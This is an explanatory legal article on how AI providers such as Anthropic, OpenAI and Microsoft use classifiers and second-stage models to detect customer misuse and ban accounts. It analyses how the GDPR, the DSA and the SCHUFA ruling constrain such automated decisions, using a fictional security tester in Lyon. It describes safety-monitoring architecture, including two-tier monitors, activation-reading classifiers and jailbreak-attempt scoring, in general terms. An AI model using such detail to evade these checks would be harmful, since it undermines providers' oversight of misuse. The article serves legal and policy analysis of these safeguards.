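# Legal limits in Europe on using AI systems to police the use of other AI systems

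## How do AI companies use AI to police their customers?

Companies that sell access to AI models (providers) set rules for how customers may use the models, and they use other AI systems to enforce those rules. Providers typically forbid using a model for scams, malware or sexual material involving children, among other things. Customers send far too many messages for employees to read, so software screens them. The software also plays a large part in misuse adjudication, which is deciding whether a customer broke the rules and what sanction follows. In Europe, this practice is subject to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect a person.

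### From a prompt to a case

Anthropic (which makes the model Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Microsoft (which sells OpenAI's models and others through its cloud platform, Azure) describe roughly the same sequence.

AI companies start with a classifier, an AI system that labels or scores a conversation or an account for a type of violation. The classifiers described in Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) are versions of Claude that Anthropic has either given special instructions or trained further for the job. Several can run at once while the customer chats, each checking for one kind of harm. For images, Anthropic also uses an older technique, in which software computes a fingerprint of each uploaded picture, called a hash, and compares it with a database of known child sexual abuse material.

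OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, describes a two-tier monitor for biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks. A fast classifier first checks whether a message touches one of those subjects. If it does, a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, identifies which threat category, if any, the answer falls into and blocks it if that category is high-risk. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read the model's activations, the numerical patterns inside it as it composes an answer. These classifiers can halt an answer midway while a separate check examines the content.

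A single prompt seldom shows whether someone is misusing a model, since a person who asks how a piece of malware works may be a student. Providers therefore combine signals from each account. Microsoft scores patterns of use by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the conduct looks intentional. Repeated jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get a model past its restrictions) raise the score. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together to look for possible cyber misuse. This method can detect conduct that looks harmful only in aggregate, such as an automated influence operation made of thousands of innocuous posts.

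### Who judges the case

Once an account's signals pass some threshold, a model or a person has to decide what they mean. Providers disclose the least about this step.

Microsoft describes its process most explicitly. By default, an AI model reviews a sample of the flagged material to confirm the system's analysis and help decide what to do. An employee may review the material when the automated review falls short of a confidence threshold in a complex context, or when no automated review is available, and can then confirm or correct the result under written guidelines. Documentation that Microsoft last revised in October 2025 summarizes this as AI review by default, with human reviewers "as necessary". With Microsoft's approval, some business customers with very confidential data can switch off human review. Automated review may continue for them, and Microsoft may limit their access if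 it detects severe or recurring abuse. On this description, a customer could lose access without any employee having read the evidence. Microsoft warns these customers that detection may be less accurate without human review.

OpenAI says that accounts over its biological, chemical or cyber thresholds may go to "deeper automated review and, in certain cases, manual review", but it does not list those cases. For its products in general, OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says only that "our team may review flagged content". Anthropic also says it combines automated systems with human review, but does not specify which it uses for which sanction.

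A "combination" could mean that an employee signs off every ban, or that software issues the bans and employees check a few afterwards. An older Anthropic statement, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, suggests the second arrangement. It describes rules and thresholds that triggered automated actions and reviews, while people audited the automated systems and decided edge cases. Anthropic's 2025 account neither repeats nor withdraws this description, so the older statement is a weak guide to current practice.

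### Sanctions and appeals

The mildest measures take effect inside the conversation. Anthropic can automatically add text to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the customer's message, to steer an answer away from spam or malware. In a narrow set of cases, it stops Claude from answering. The next steps are to warn the customer and, in severe cases, terminate the account. Before suspending or banning a customer, OpenAI may switch the account to a setting that blocks more, invite the customer to apply for vetted access, or withdraw the model's most advanced biological or cyber capabilities.

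When a business connects its own software to a model, one user's conduct can cause all its users to lose access. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, suspicious activity above a threshold can lead to a temporary cut-off, apparently of seven days. If the business tags each of its users with an identifier, OpenAI can cut off only the user concerned, "after human review and warnings". Without identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access, and OpenAI mentions no human review for that broader cut-off.

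AI companies report child sexual abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house that passes the reports to police forces. OpenAI made 126,597 reports between January and June 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. Anthropic made 15,079. Most of Anthropic's came from matching file hashes against databases of known material, but 2,018 came from a classifier that recognises material not yet in any database, so those reports began with a model's assessment of an image.

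Customers can appeal a decision they think is wrong. At Anthropic, they log in to the closed account and submit a form to the company's Safeguards team. Banned customers can usually export their data through the same login, though Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. OpenAI includes an appeal link in its notification email and also has a web form. Microsoft emails customers about its finding and typically gives them a chance to explain or fix the problem before it cuts off access, unless the abuse is severe or recurring.

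### How many accounts, and how many mistakes

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts worldwide between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day (Anthropic, 2026). It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. In the second half of 2025, it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans (Anthropic, 2026). It banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 1.1 million in the second half of 2024. The percentages below use these rounded totals.

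| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per ban | Appeals that succeeded | Bans reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–Dec 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| Jan–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–Dec 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| Jan–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

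Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold between late 2025 and early 2026, and reversals rose about twenty-five-fold. Anthropic does not explain either increase. Appeals became three times as likely to succeed, which could mean that Anthropic wrongly banned more people or that its reviewers became more willing to admit mistakes.

The totals also include bans for reasons other than misuse of the model. Anthropic acts on breaches of its consumer and commercial terms and of its Supported Region Policy, which lists the places where it offers its services, and it names "account creation from an unsupported location" as a ground for a ban. One person with a script can open thousands of accounts. Anthropic does not break down the bans by ground, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 11.4 million were based on a classifier's analysis of a conversation. The reports for 2024 and early 2025 mention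 only the Usage Policy, so the first two rows of the table may cover fewer grounds. This change in wording cannot explain the sharp increase in 2026, because the two latest reports describe the same grounds.

The 0.37% figure is the share of bans that Anthropic reversed on appeal. It isn't an error rate, because most banned customers never appealed. Some had no case, but others may have opened a new account, gone to a competitor, or never learned that they could appeal. If every wrongly banned customer appealed and won, Anthropic made about 42,000 mistakes in the first half of 2026. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones turned out to be, it made about 1.2 million. The second assumption is probably too pessimistic, since many of the accounts may have been fakes whose owners had no reason to appeal, but the published totals are compatible with either number.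 The totals would also miss any mistake that Anthropic's reviewers failed to recognise on appeal.

OpenAI publishes no directly comparable figures. Its transparency page counts government requests and child-safety reports but gives no total for bans or appeals. OpenAI also files yearly figures under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on how online intermediaries moderate content, but these don't isolate bans. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* shows that the company counts warnings as suspensions and counts each action separately when it takes several over one piece of content. Its account closures also have mixed causes. In Italy, for instance, OpenAI disables the account of a customer who has not completed an age check within 60 days. Microsoft's documentation explains the process but gives no counts.

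There is some direct evidence that OpenAI has suspended users by mistake, but not enough to calculate an error rate. Pulsetic's copy of a status notice, *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), records that on 5 June 2026 OpenAI restored access to "incorrectly suspended users" within about three hours. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a support representative mentioned a mass suspension, apparently the same one, although the representative dated it to 5 July. The representative added that a specialised team had manually reviewed the complaining customer's case, which was separate. So people do decide some appeals at OpenAI, but it is not known how many.

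### The GDPR in outline

The GDPR governs the handling of personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identifiable living person. For a customer of an AI service, this includes the name and email address on the account, the prompts the customer types, and what the provider infers about the customer, such as a classifier's score for "cyber abuse" attached to the account.

A company's duties under the law depend on its role. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. A provider that examines consumers' conversations to enforce its own rules is a controller, since it chose the purpose. The roles are harder to assign with business customers. A firm whose staff use a model at work is usually the controller of what they type, and the provider is its processor. But a provider that searches the same text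 for breaches of its own rules is using it for its own purpose.

The GDPR applies throughout the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and binds foreign companies that offer services to people there. American providers often work through Irish subsidiaries. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) names Anthropic Ireland, Limited as the company that provides Claude.ai in the EU, and OpenAI's European reports come from OpenAI Ireland Limited.

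Each country has a supervisory authority, a data protection regulator that investigates complaints, can order a company to change what it does, and can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In France this is the CNIL, and in the Netherlands it is the AP. When a company operates across borders, the regulator in the country of its main European establishment normally leads the case. For a company based in Dublin, that is the Irish Data Protection Commission. The regulators agree on common guidance in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which is influential but does not bind judges. The Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg has the final say on what the GDPR means. A national court that is unsure how to interpret a provision can refer the question of law to the Court of Justice, whose answer binds courts across the EU. The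 national court then decides the dispute.

The GDPR protects only human beings. If a provider closes a limited company's account, the company has no rights under the GDPR, however much business it loses, and has to rely on its contract or on other laws. The company's employees do have rights over data about themselves, including prompts they typed at work and any scores the provider gave them individually. A sole trader has the same protection as a consumer because the law does not separate the business from its owner, so information about the business account is information about a person.

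### An invented case: the security tester in Lyon

Honest customers who work on cybersecurity can easily trigger a classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could come from a programmer who wants to fix the code or from someone planning to break in. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate security research, and it calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool". It runs a vetted-access programme partly for this reason. Anthropic also has a Cyber Verification Program, listed among the help articles under its *Safeguards*.

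Vetting may not always protect customers from losing their accounts. In June 2026 several people wrote on OpenAI's forum, in the thread *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, that OpenAI had closed their paid accounts although it had approved them for cybersecurity work. One poster complained that OpenAI had rejected an appeal within ten minutes. Another quoted an email in which OpenAI admitted that it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account. Nobody has verified these stories, and the posters may have left things out.

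This case and the provider in it are fictional. A security tester in Lyon works as a sole trader. Companies hire her to break into their systems, with written permission, and report the weaknesses she finds. She pays monthly for an AI service, which she uses to read code and write small programs proving that a weakness is real. During a job for an online shop, a classifier labels several of her conversations as cyber abuse. The score for her account passes a threshold, a second model reviews a summary of her activity and confirms the label, and the provider closes the account. The provider sends her an email citing its usage policy, but doesn't identify any particular conversation or tell her whether a person looked at her case before the account was closed. Her notes for the job are in the account, and her report to the shop is due in four days. She files an appeal and attaches her contract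 with the shop.

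## May a provider have an AI read conversations for signs of misuse?

Before the provider closed the Lyon tester's account, its software had read her conversations, labelled some of them and added up a score. Under the GDPR, each of these steps counts as processing personal data, which requires one of the six legal grounds in Article 6(1) even if no sanction follows. Providers can usually find a ground for ordinary screening, but they have much more trouble with conversations that reveal someone's health or politics, and with labels that amount to an accusation of crime.

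### Why providers turn to legitimate interests

Consent is a poor ground for monitoring because people can withdraw it at any time, and a scammer would. Every customer accepts the usage policy on signing up, but that alone doesn't make contract a valid ground. In *Meta Platforms* (2023), a case about Facebook's data collection, the Court of Justice limited this ground to processing that is objectively indispensable to the service the customer signed up for. The tester pays for help with code, and the provider could give her that help without scoring her for cyber abuse.

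A legal obligation to monitor would also allow this, but most providers don't have one. Article 8 of the DSA prevents governments from requiring online intermediaries to monitor everything they carry or store. Narrower duties exist, for example for websites that host large amounts of copyrighted work. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025) adds that any law imposing such a duty must be clear and precise and indicate when a company may process the data. A provider that chooses to screen every prompt can't rely on such a law.

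This leaves Article 6(1)(f), which permits processing that is necessary for the "legitimate interests" of the controller or someone else, unless the interests and rights of the person concerned outweigh them. The EDPB finalised its general guidance on this ground, *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), on 10 November 2026. Under the guidelines, a company has to meet three conditions (a legitimate interest, necessity, and a favourable balance) and should assess and document them before it starts processing. The EDPB also warns companies against choosing this ground just because it looks less demanding.

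### The three conditions in Lyon

An interest is legitimate only if it is lawful, clearly articulated and real at the time. The provider in Lyon wants to stop people from using its model to break into computers, and that interest easily qualifies. The GDPR's preamble gives fraud prevention and network security as examples of legitimate interests.

It is harder for the provider to show necessity, meaning that it could not reasonably achieve its aim just as effectively by less intrusive means. One alternative might be to block each dangerous answer and keep no record of who asked. The provider would reply that people can split a harmful project into requests that look innocent one at a time, so it has to link the requests to an account. That is a good reason to keep a score for each account, but a weaker one for storing full transcripts for years or having a second model read conversations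 that no classifier has flagged.

The last condition is a balancing test, for which the EDPB lists several factors, including the impact on the person, what the person could reasonably expect, and any extra safeguards. A security professional who has read a provider's usage policy probably expects some screening. But the conversations are private, and she can lose the account over a high score and, with it, her job for the shop. A security purpose does not decide the balance by itself. Privacy World's *Balancing the Scales* (2024) notes that the Board cautioned, in the 2024 draft of its guidance, that some security measures involve extensive and possibly intrusive analysis of what people write.

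On these facts, the screening probably passes if the provider tells customers about it, limits what it keeps and corrects its mistakes. The tester could still object under Article 21 on grounds relating to her situation. The provider would then have to stop unless it could show compelling reasons that override hers. Her contract with the shop would be useful evidence that the label on her account is wrong.

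### The regulators' guidance on voluntary detection

The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) address something close to this practice. The EDPB adopted the final version on 17 September 2026 and announced it four days later, replacing the consultation draft it had published in September 2025.

Online intermediaries that don't know about illegal material their users store or send are generally not liable for it. Under Article 7 of the DSA, they don't lose this protection merely because they search for such material in good faith. In the part of the draft on Article 7, the EDPB called legitimate interests the most suitable legal ground for a voluntary search. It had no doubt that protecting users from illegal content is a legitimate interest, "in particular" where the content could reach the public through an online platform.

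AI providers can rely on this reasoning only in part. Most conversations with a chatbot reach nobody except the customer, so the emphasis on public dissemination helps AI providers less than it helps social networks. Article 7 also covers only illegal content, while usage policies forbid much that is legal. For example, writing a jailbreak prompt is usually not in itself a crime. For such rules, a provider has to make its own case that its interest is legitimate.

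The draft also dealt with mistakes. The EDPB observed that some detection technologies have rather high error rates, and that even a low rate can produce a great many errors on a very large service. Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are real misuse. Its classifier catches all 100 and wrongly flags only one innocent conversation in 10,000. It will still flag about 1,000 innocent conversations a day, so roughly ten out of eleven flags are wrong. Such a classifier can't safely close accounts by itself. A second, more careful model can remove many of the wrong flags, which is one reason why providers use two stages.

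Because of these risks, the draft treated a data protection impact assessment as probably mandatory. In this assessment, the company analyses in writing the risks to people and how it will reduce them, and it has to finish before it starts the monitoring. Misuse detection matches several of the regulators' warning signs, such as scoring people and monitoring them systematically. If the assessment shows a high risk that the company cannot reduce, the company has to consult its supervisory authority before going ahead.

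The EDPB also warned that a decision can be unlawful even if the search that led to it was lawful. Article 22 may prohibit a decision to remove content if software makes it without meaningful human involvement, or if the person deciding draws strongly on the software's recommendation.

### What critics said, and what changed

The EDPB (2026) received 33 responses to the draft, 18 of them from companies and business associations. DOT Europe (2025), a trade association for internet companies, thought the draft was too sceptical of automation. It objected that the remark about error rates would go out of date as the technology changed. It also said the test was so strict that opponents could use even minor mistakes to argue that the whole system was unlawful. Finally, it argued that moderation mostly enforces terms that users have "consented to by using the service", and that most moderation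 decisions are too minor for Article 22 to apply.

By contrast, the civil liberties network EDRi warned in its *Consultation Response by European Digital Rights for the Draft EDPB Guidelines* (2025) of "lawful-basis inflation", in which companies automatically invoke legal obligation or legitimate interests for anything connected with the DSA. It argued that nobody should presume large-scale automated moderation is necessary when the systems themselves create new risks of error, discrimination and self-censorship.

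DOT Europe reasonably objects to the age of the evidence. The draft supported its remark on error rates with a 2023 study of technology for finding child sexual abuse material, which is weak evidence of how accurately a language model reads text in 2026. The point about scale still holds for better models, though, as the 42,000 bans that Anthropic reversed in half a year suggest. The argument from consent is weak, because clicking through terms of service is not the freely given, specific consent that the GDPR requires.

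Industry got some of what it wanted in the final version. The draft had said that detection should avoid personal data altogether where possible. According to the EDPB, the final text acknowledges that companies often need personal data to detect illegal content, and a new paragraph clarifies the legal ground for voluntary searches.

### Health, religion and politics in the chat log

The GDPR gives stricter protection to special category data, meaning data that reveal matters such as health, politics, religion or sex life. Article 9 forbids companies to process such data unless one of ten exceptions applies. Legitimate interests is not one of them, so a provider that has passed the three-part test still needs an exception.

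People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, so a classifier that reads every conversation will read those details too. In *Meta Platforms*, the Court of Justice held that it doesn't matter whether the company was trying to obtain sensitive information. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition on processing sensitive data.

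Companies find this reading unworkable. One respondent told the EDPB that applying Article 9 to incidentally processed data could hinder the removal of illegal and harmful content. DOT Europe, commenting on advertising, proposed that data should count as sensitive only when a company draws a sensitive conclusion about a user and then uses it. Under that rule, a company could run a malware classifier on a conversation that mentions a customer's diabetes without breaching Article 9. The Court's wording leaves little room for this rule, and the rule would not help with classifiers for self-harm or violent extremism, which work by drawing conclusions about a person's mental health or political beliefs.

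Few of the exceptions fit. As before, the people whom the provider most wants to watch would refuse to give explicit consent. The exception for information that people have manifestly made public doesn't cover private chats. The exception for "substantial public interest" fits best, but a company can use it only on the basis of an EU or national law that includes safeguards. The final guidelines may help, because the EDPB says they recognise content moderation as a matter of substantial public interest. But that recognition appears in the part about handling other people's reports of illegal content, so it may not cover a provider that searches on its own initiative. Article 22(4) adds conditions if a machine also takes the resulting decision alone.

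### Suspected crimes and shared ban lists

Article 10 restricts the processing of data "relating to criminal convictions and offences". A private company may process such data only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law authorises the processing and provides safeguards. Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in France, so the tester's label, "cyber abuse", may come close to an accusation of crime.

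In *GC and Others* (2019), a case about search results, the Court of Justice held that information about a criminal investigation or trial falls under the special rules on data about criminal offences, even if the offence is never proven. The state had already brought proceedings in that case, so the ruling does not settle whether the rules also cover a suspicion held only by a company. A provider can lower its risk by recording what it observed ("asked for code that exploits a known weakness") and which of its own rules that breached, and leaving out any conclusion that the customer committed a crime. This will not always be enough, since a label for fraud or child abuse material describes a crime however the provider phrases it.

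If Article 10 does apply, the answer depends on national law. The French data protection act allows only a short list of parties to process offence data, and it covers people living in France even when the company is based elsewhere. A company may process such data to prepare or pursue a legal claim as a victim, for as long as that purpose requires. A provider could call itself a victim if someone attacked its own servers, but would struggle to if the target were an online shop. Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 is more permissive and allows processing necessary to prevent injury to people or damage to property. Irish law could therefore allow a provider in Dublin to apply a label to a customer in Lyon that French law forbids.

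These rules restrict shared ban lists most. Providers have a reason to tell one another whom they have banned, because a banned customer can open an account with a competitor the same day. If the provider in Lyon sent its competitors the tester's email address and payment details, marked "cyber abuse", each recipient would need its own legal ground for using the entry, and the providers would probably be joint controllers of the list. Hashing the email address would not take the entry outside the GDPR, since the list is useful only if each recipient can match the hash to one of its own customers.

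The balance of interests also shifts against the providers. A mistaken ban by one company deprives the tester of one tool, but a mistaken entry on a shared list could shut her out of every major AI service, and an appeal to the first company would not necessarily correct the other companies' copies. Dutch law reflects this concern by normally requiring companies to get a permit from the AP, the Dutch regulator, before they share criminal data outside their own corporate group. Providers face much less legal risk when they exchange information about methods, such as malware samples or the wording of a new jailbreak, as long as it doesn't identify a customer.

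### When the customer is a business

If the tester instead worked for a security firm that bought the AI service for its staff, the provider would normally be the firm's processor. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, it could then use what she types only on the firm's documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires otherwise. A processor that decides for itself why and how to use the data becomes a controller for that use.

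One of a provider's two options is to write the monitoring into the contract as an instruction from the customer. The customer then needs its own legal ground for having its employees' prompts screened, and has to tell them about the screening. This works reasonably well for narrow security purposes, such as detecting a stolen password, since the GDPR obliges processors to keep data secure. It is less convincing when the provider enforces its own usage policy, chooses the classifiers and would go on monitoring if the customer told it to stop. The provider has then chosen the purpose of the monitoring, even if the contract describes it as the customer's instruction.

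The more candid approach is for the provider to accept that it is a controller for misuse detection. It must then pass the three-part test itself, for people with whom it may have no contract. It must also inform them, usually through the customer, and the customer needs a justification for letting the provider use the data in this way. An employee may never have seen the provider's usage policy. Someone who types a question into a bank's chatbot may not even know which company's model produces the answers, so it is hard to say that they expected that company to look for misuse. Microsoft lets approved customers switch off human review, which reduces the intrusion, but automated review continues and the option does not change who chose its purpose.

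### Duties that push providers towards monitoring

Other European laws give providers reasons to look more closely. The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model poses such risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required the developers of these models to assess and mitigate systemic risks and to track and report serious incidents, both of which would be hard to do without looking at how people use the models.

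The Act does not spell out how, but a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 gives more detail. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act. It mentions monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs as a possible safeguard, and collecting information about breaches of the model's usage rules as a way to follow the model after release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused.

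Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards* reports that the Commission has classed ChatGPT as large enough for the DSA's extra rules on policing illegal content. Services in this class must assess and manage the systemic risks they create, and the EDPB considers that a company which identifies such risks will probably also have to carry out a data protection impact assessment. According to Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026), a proposed EU KIDS Act would impose age restrictions and safety-by-design requirements on AI chatbots and other services.

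None of this exempts a provider from the GDPR. The AI Act and the DSA both apply "without prejudice" to it, so a company must comply with the GDPR as well. Article 55 of the AI Act also looks too imprecise to serve as a legal obligation to read conversations, since it does not mention them. But it can still affect the three-part test. Wünschelbaum, in *Without Prejudice to What?*, argues that one can't judge whether an interest is legitimate without looking at the other laws that apply, and that what the law requires of companies shapes what people can reasonably expect from them. On this view, the AI Act strengthens a provider's case for screening for the subjects the Act is concerned with, such as biological weapons and serious cyber attacks, but adds little to the case for catching spam.

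### Referring conversations to the police

Sometimes a provider reports a user to the authorities as well as closing the account. In September 2026, police in Florida arrested a woman on a charge of making written threats, after Anthropic told the authorities that she had written to Claude about attacking a sheriff's office. In June 2025, OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police. The account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026.

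*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) starts from these two cases. It sets out eight criteria for a justified referral, drawn mainly from American rules on when therapists and email companies may break confidentiality. The criteria include serious danger to life or safety, review by a person, and disclosing only what is necessary. Three of the researchers then read 27 public documents from six American companies to see how many of the criteria the companies had disclosed.

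| Company | Stated grounds for telling the authorities or others | Does a person decide? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Yes, trained staff |
| Microsoft | Emergencies involving death or serious injury; crimes against the company, its staff or its customers | Not stated |
| Anthropic | Serious harm to any person or to property | Not stated |
| Meta | Emergencies, protection of rights and property, fraud prevention and others | Not stated |
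| Google | Harm to rights, property or safety | Not stated |
| xAI | Protection of rights, property and personal safety | Not stated |

OpenAI has the narrowest grounds for referral of the six companies, but only if its safety notice prevails over its privacy policy. The notice gives the narrow ground shown in the table, while the policy still allows sharing with governments to protect property, among other purposes. OpenAI does not say which text prevails. If the privacy policy does, then, as Cheon and colleagues point out, no company has limited its referrals to threats to life or safety. None of the six disclosed which facts trigger a referral or said that it tells the customer afterwards.

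The study covers what companies publish, and their internal rules may be stricter. The researchers wrote their own criteria, although they agreed unanimously on 41 of 48 judgments. No document had different referral criteria for different countries. This is the most useful finding for Europeans because European law does not treat all these grounds alike. Article 18 of the DSA requires hosting services to inform the authorities when they become aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. A provider that counts as a hosting service can therefore rely on a legal obligation to report in a case like Tumbler Ridge, if what it knows raises a suspicion of such a crime.

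A provider has no such support for reporting a suspected fraud or an attack on an online shop. Matheson's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on legitimate interests* reports that the Court of Justice ruled on this question in *Meta Platforms*. The court held that helping the police to fight crime is a legitimate interest, but not one that a commercial company can claim as its own, because it is unrelated to the company's business. The company may be able to rely on the interest of a third party, such as the shop, but would then have to weigh that interest against those of its own customer. The duty to report what a provider happens to find also does not entitle it to search. The EDPB pointed to a passage in the DSA's preamble stating that the DSA gives hosting services no legal basis for profiling their users to identify possible crimes.

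## When does an AI's verdict on a customer fall under Article 22?

Closing a customer's account can break the law even if the provider was entitled to screen the conversation. Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if that decision has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The article expressly includes profiling, which the GDPR defines as any automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as behaviour or reliability, so attaching a misuse score to an account counts as profiling.

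A ban falls under Article 22 only if it is a decision, rests solely on automated processing, and has a legal or similarly significant effect. The provider may then impose it only if the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the customer, EU or national law authorises it, or the customer has explicitly consented. If a ban does not meet all three conditions, the provider needs none of these exceptions, but the rest of the GDPR still applies.

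Closing the Lyon tester's account was clearly a decision. The tester doesn't know whether a person was involved, and the provider may argue that losing a monthly subscription is only a nuisance.

### An old dispute about the word "right"

Article 22(1) is worded as a right, so a company could argue that its software may decide until somebody objects. The Article 29 Working Party, the group of EU data protection regulators that preceded the EDPB, rejected that argument in draft guidelines in 2017. It described the article as a prohibition that binds companies whether or not anyone complains. IAPP's *Did the WP29 misinterpret the GDPR on automated decision-making?* quotes Elle Todd, a London lawyer, who pointed out that the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) seemed to see it instead as a right that people may exercise. The legal scholar Luca Tosoni later defended the ICO's reading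 at length. Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, still called the question unsettled six months before the Court of Justice answered it.

Whether Article 22 is a prohibition or only a right to object matters a great deal to a company that bans millions of people. Anthropic received about 3.5 appeals for every 100 accounts it banned in the first half of 2026. If Article 22 were only a right to object, a provider that banned people using software alone would have to justify only the few bans that people contested, but if it is a prohibition, the provider needs a justification for all of them.

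In *OQ v Land Hessen* (7 December 2023), which lawyers call SCHUFA after the company involved, the Court of Justice held that Article 22(1) "lays down a prohibition in principle" that applies even if the person affected does not invoke it.

### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells banks and other businesses how likely someone is to pay. It calculates a person's score by grouping them with people who have similar characteristics, on the assumption that they will behave alike. A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong.

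SCHUFA told her the score, 85.96% according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), and outlined its method in broad terms. It refused to say which facts it had used or how it had weighted them, because it considered these a trade secret. It also said it only supplied information, and its business customers made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint in 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether the score itself could be an automated decision.

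The Court of Justice read the first condition, a "decision", broadly, because the GDPR's preamble says that a decision "may include a measure" and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The result of a calculation can therefore be a decision. The second condition was met because SCHUFA undoubtedly produced its scores automatically. On the third, the seriousness of the effect, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. The Court concluded that producing the score is itself an automated decision where the recipient "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. Because this includes terminating a contract, the ruling comes close to account bans.

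The Court also wanted to close a gap that would let two companies escape Article 22 by dividing the work between them. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ an explanation of the logic behind her score. The bank might owe her one but could not give it, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. By treating the score as a decision, the Court put the duty to explain on SCHUFA, which had that information.

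SCHUFA did not necessarily have to stop scoring, because a German statute might have authorised the practice. The Court left that question to the Wiesbaden judges, who had already expressed serious doubts that the statute was compatible with EU law.

In the Verfassungsblog commentary, Nathan Genicot welcomed the result but found an awkward consequence. The same score counts as a decision when a bank follows it blindly but not when a bank treats it as one factor among several. Yet the scoring company has to tell people about automated decisions when it handles their data, possibly long before it knows how a buyer will use the score.

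### A score passed to a colleague

SCHUFA and the bank were separate businesses, but an AI provider usually runs the classifier, the second model and any human review itself. It is unsettled whether a score that never leaves the company can be a decision in its own right.

Much of the Court's concern about a gap does not apply here, because it described the gap as arising where "three stakeholders are involved". If the provider in Lyon closes the tester's account, it has made the decision itself and knows how its classifier works, so she can address all her questions to one company. The provider could also point to the word "solely". Davis and Schwemer, who argue that recommendations should often count as decisions, acknowledge the objection that their reading gives this word little effect. They also cite the legal scholar Lee Bygrave, who distinguishes deciding about a person, which means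 taking a stance towards them, from preparing or supporting a decision.

The rest of the reasoning carries over well, because the Court asked how far the score determined the outcome, and a score can determine it just as fully when its recipient works for the same company. Two weeks after SCHUFA, Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), ruled on profiling by the country's public employment service. The service's own advisers made the final decision under internal guidelines, but the Austrian data protection authority objected that nobody could enforce those guidelines and that an adviser might sometimes rely on the profile alone. The court held that profiling is itself an automated decision if it strongly guides a later one. The EDPB's draft guidelines on the DSA took a similar view, warning about a person who draws strongly on a software recommendation to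 remove content. A provider that relies on the company boundary alone therefore takes a considerable risk.

It is harder to say how to prove that a reviewer "draws strongly" on a score. In SCHUFA, the evidence was that low scores nearly always led to refusals, but in misuse review a high rate of agreement is ambiguous. Suppose a classifier flags 100 accounts and is right about 98 of them. A careful reviewer will close 98 accounts, and a careless one who confirms every flag will close 100. Their rates of agreement with the classifier are almost the same, although only the careful reviewer has assessed the accounts. A court would learn more from what the reviewer decided about the two innocent customers, or from a test in which the provider deliberately added wrong flags to the queue.

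The dispute about in-house scores matters when a reviewer really examines the case but still gives the score great weight. If the reviewer approves a ban without really looking at the case, the ban itself is solely automated, so the customer can challenge it without challenging the score.

### A score bought from a vendor

Some companies sell moderation tools or risk scores to others. If the provider in Lyon bought its cyber-abuse score from such a vendor, the facts would look more like those in SCHUFA, but much would depend on the vendor's role.

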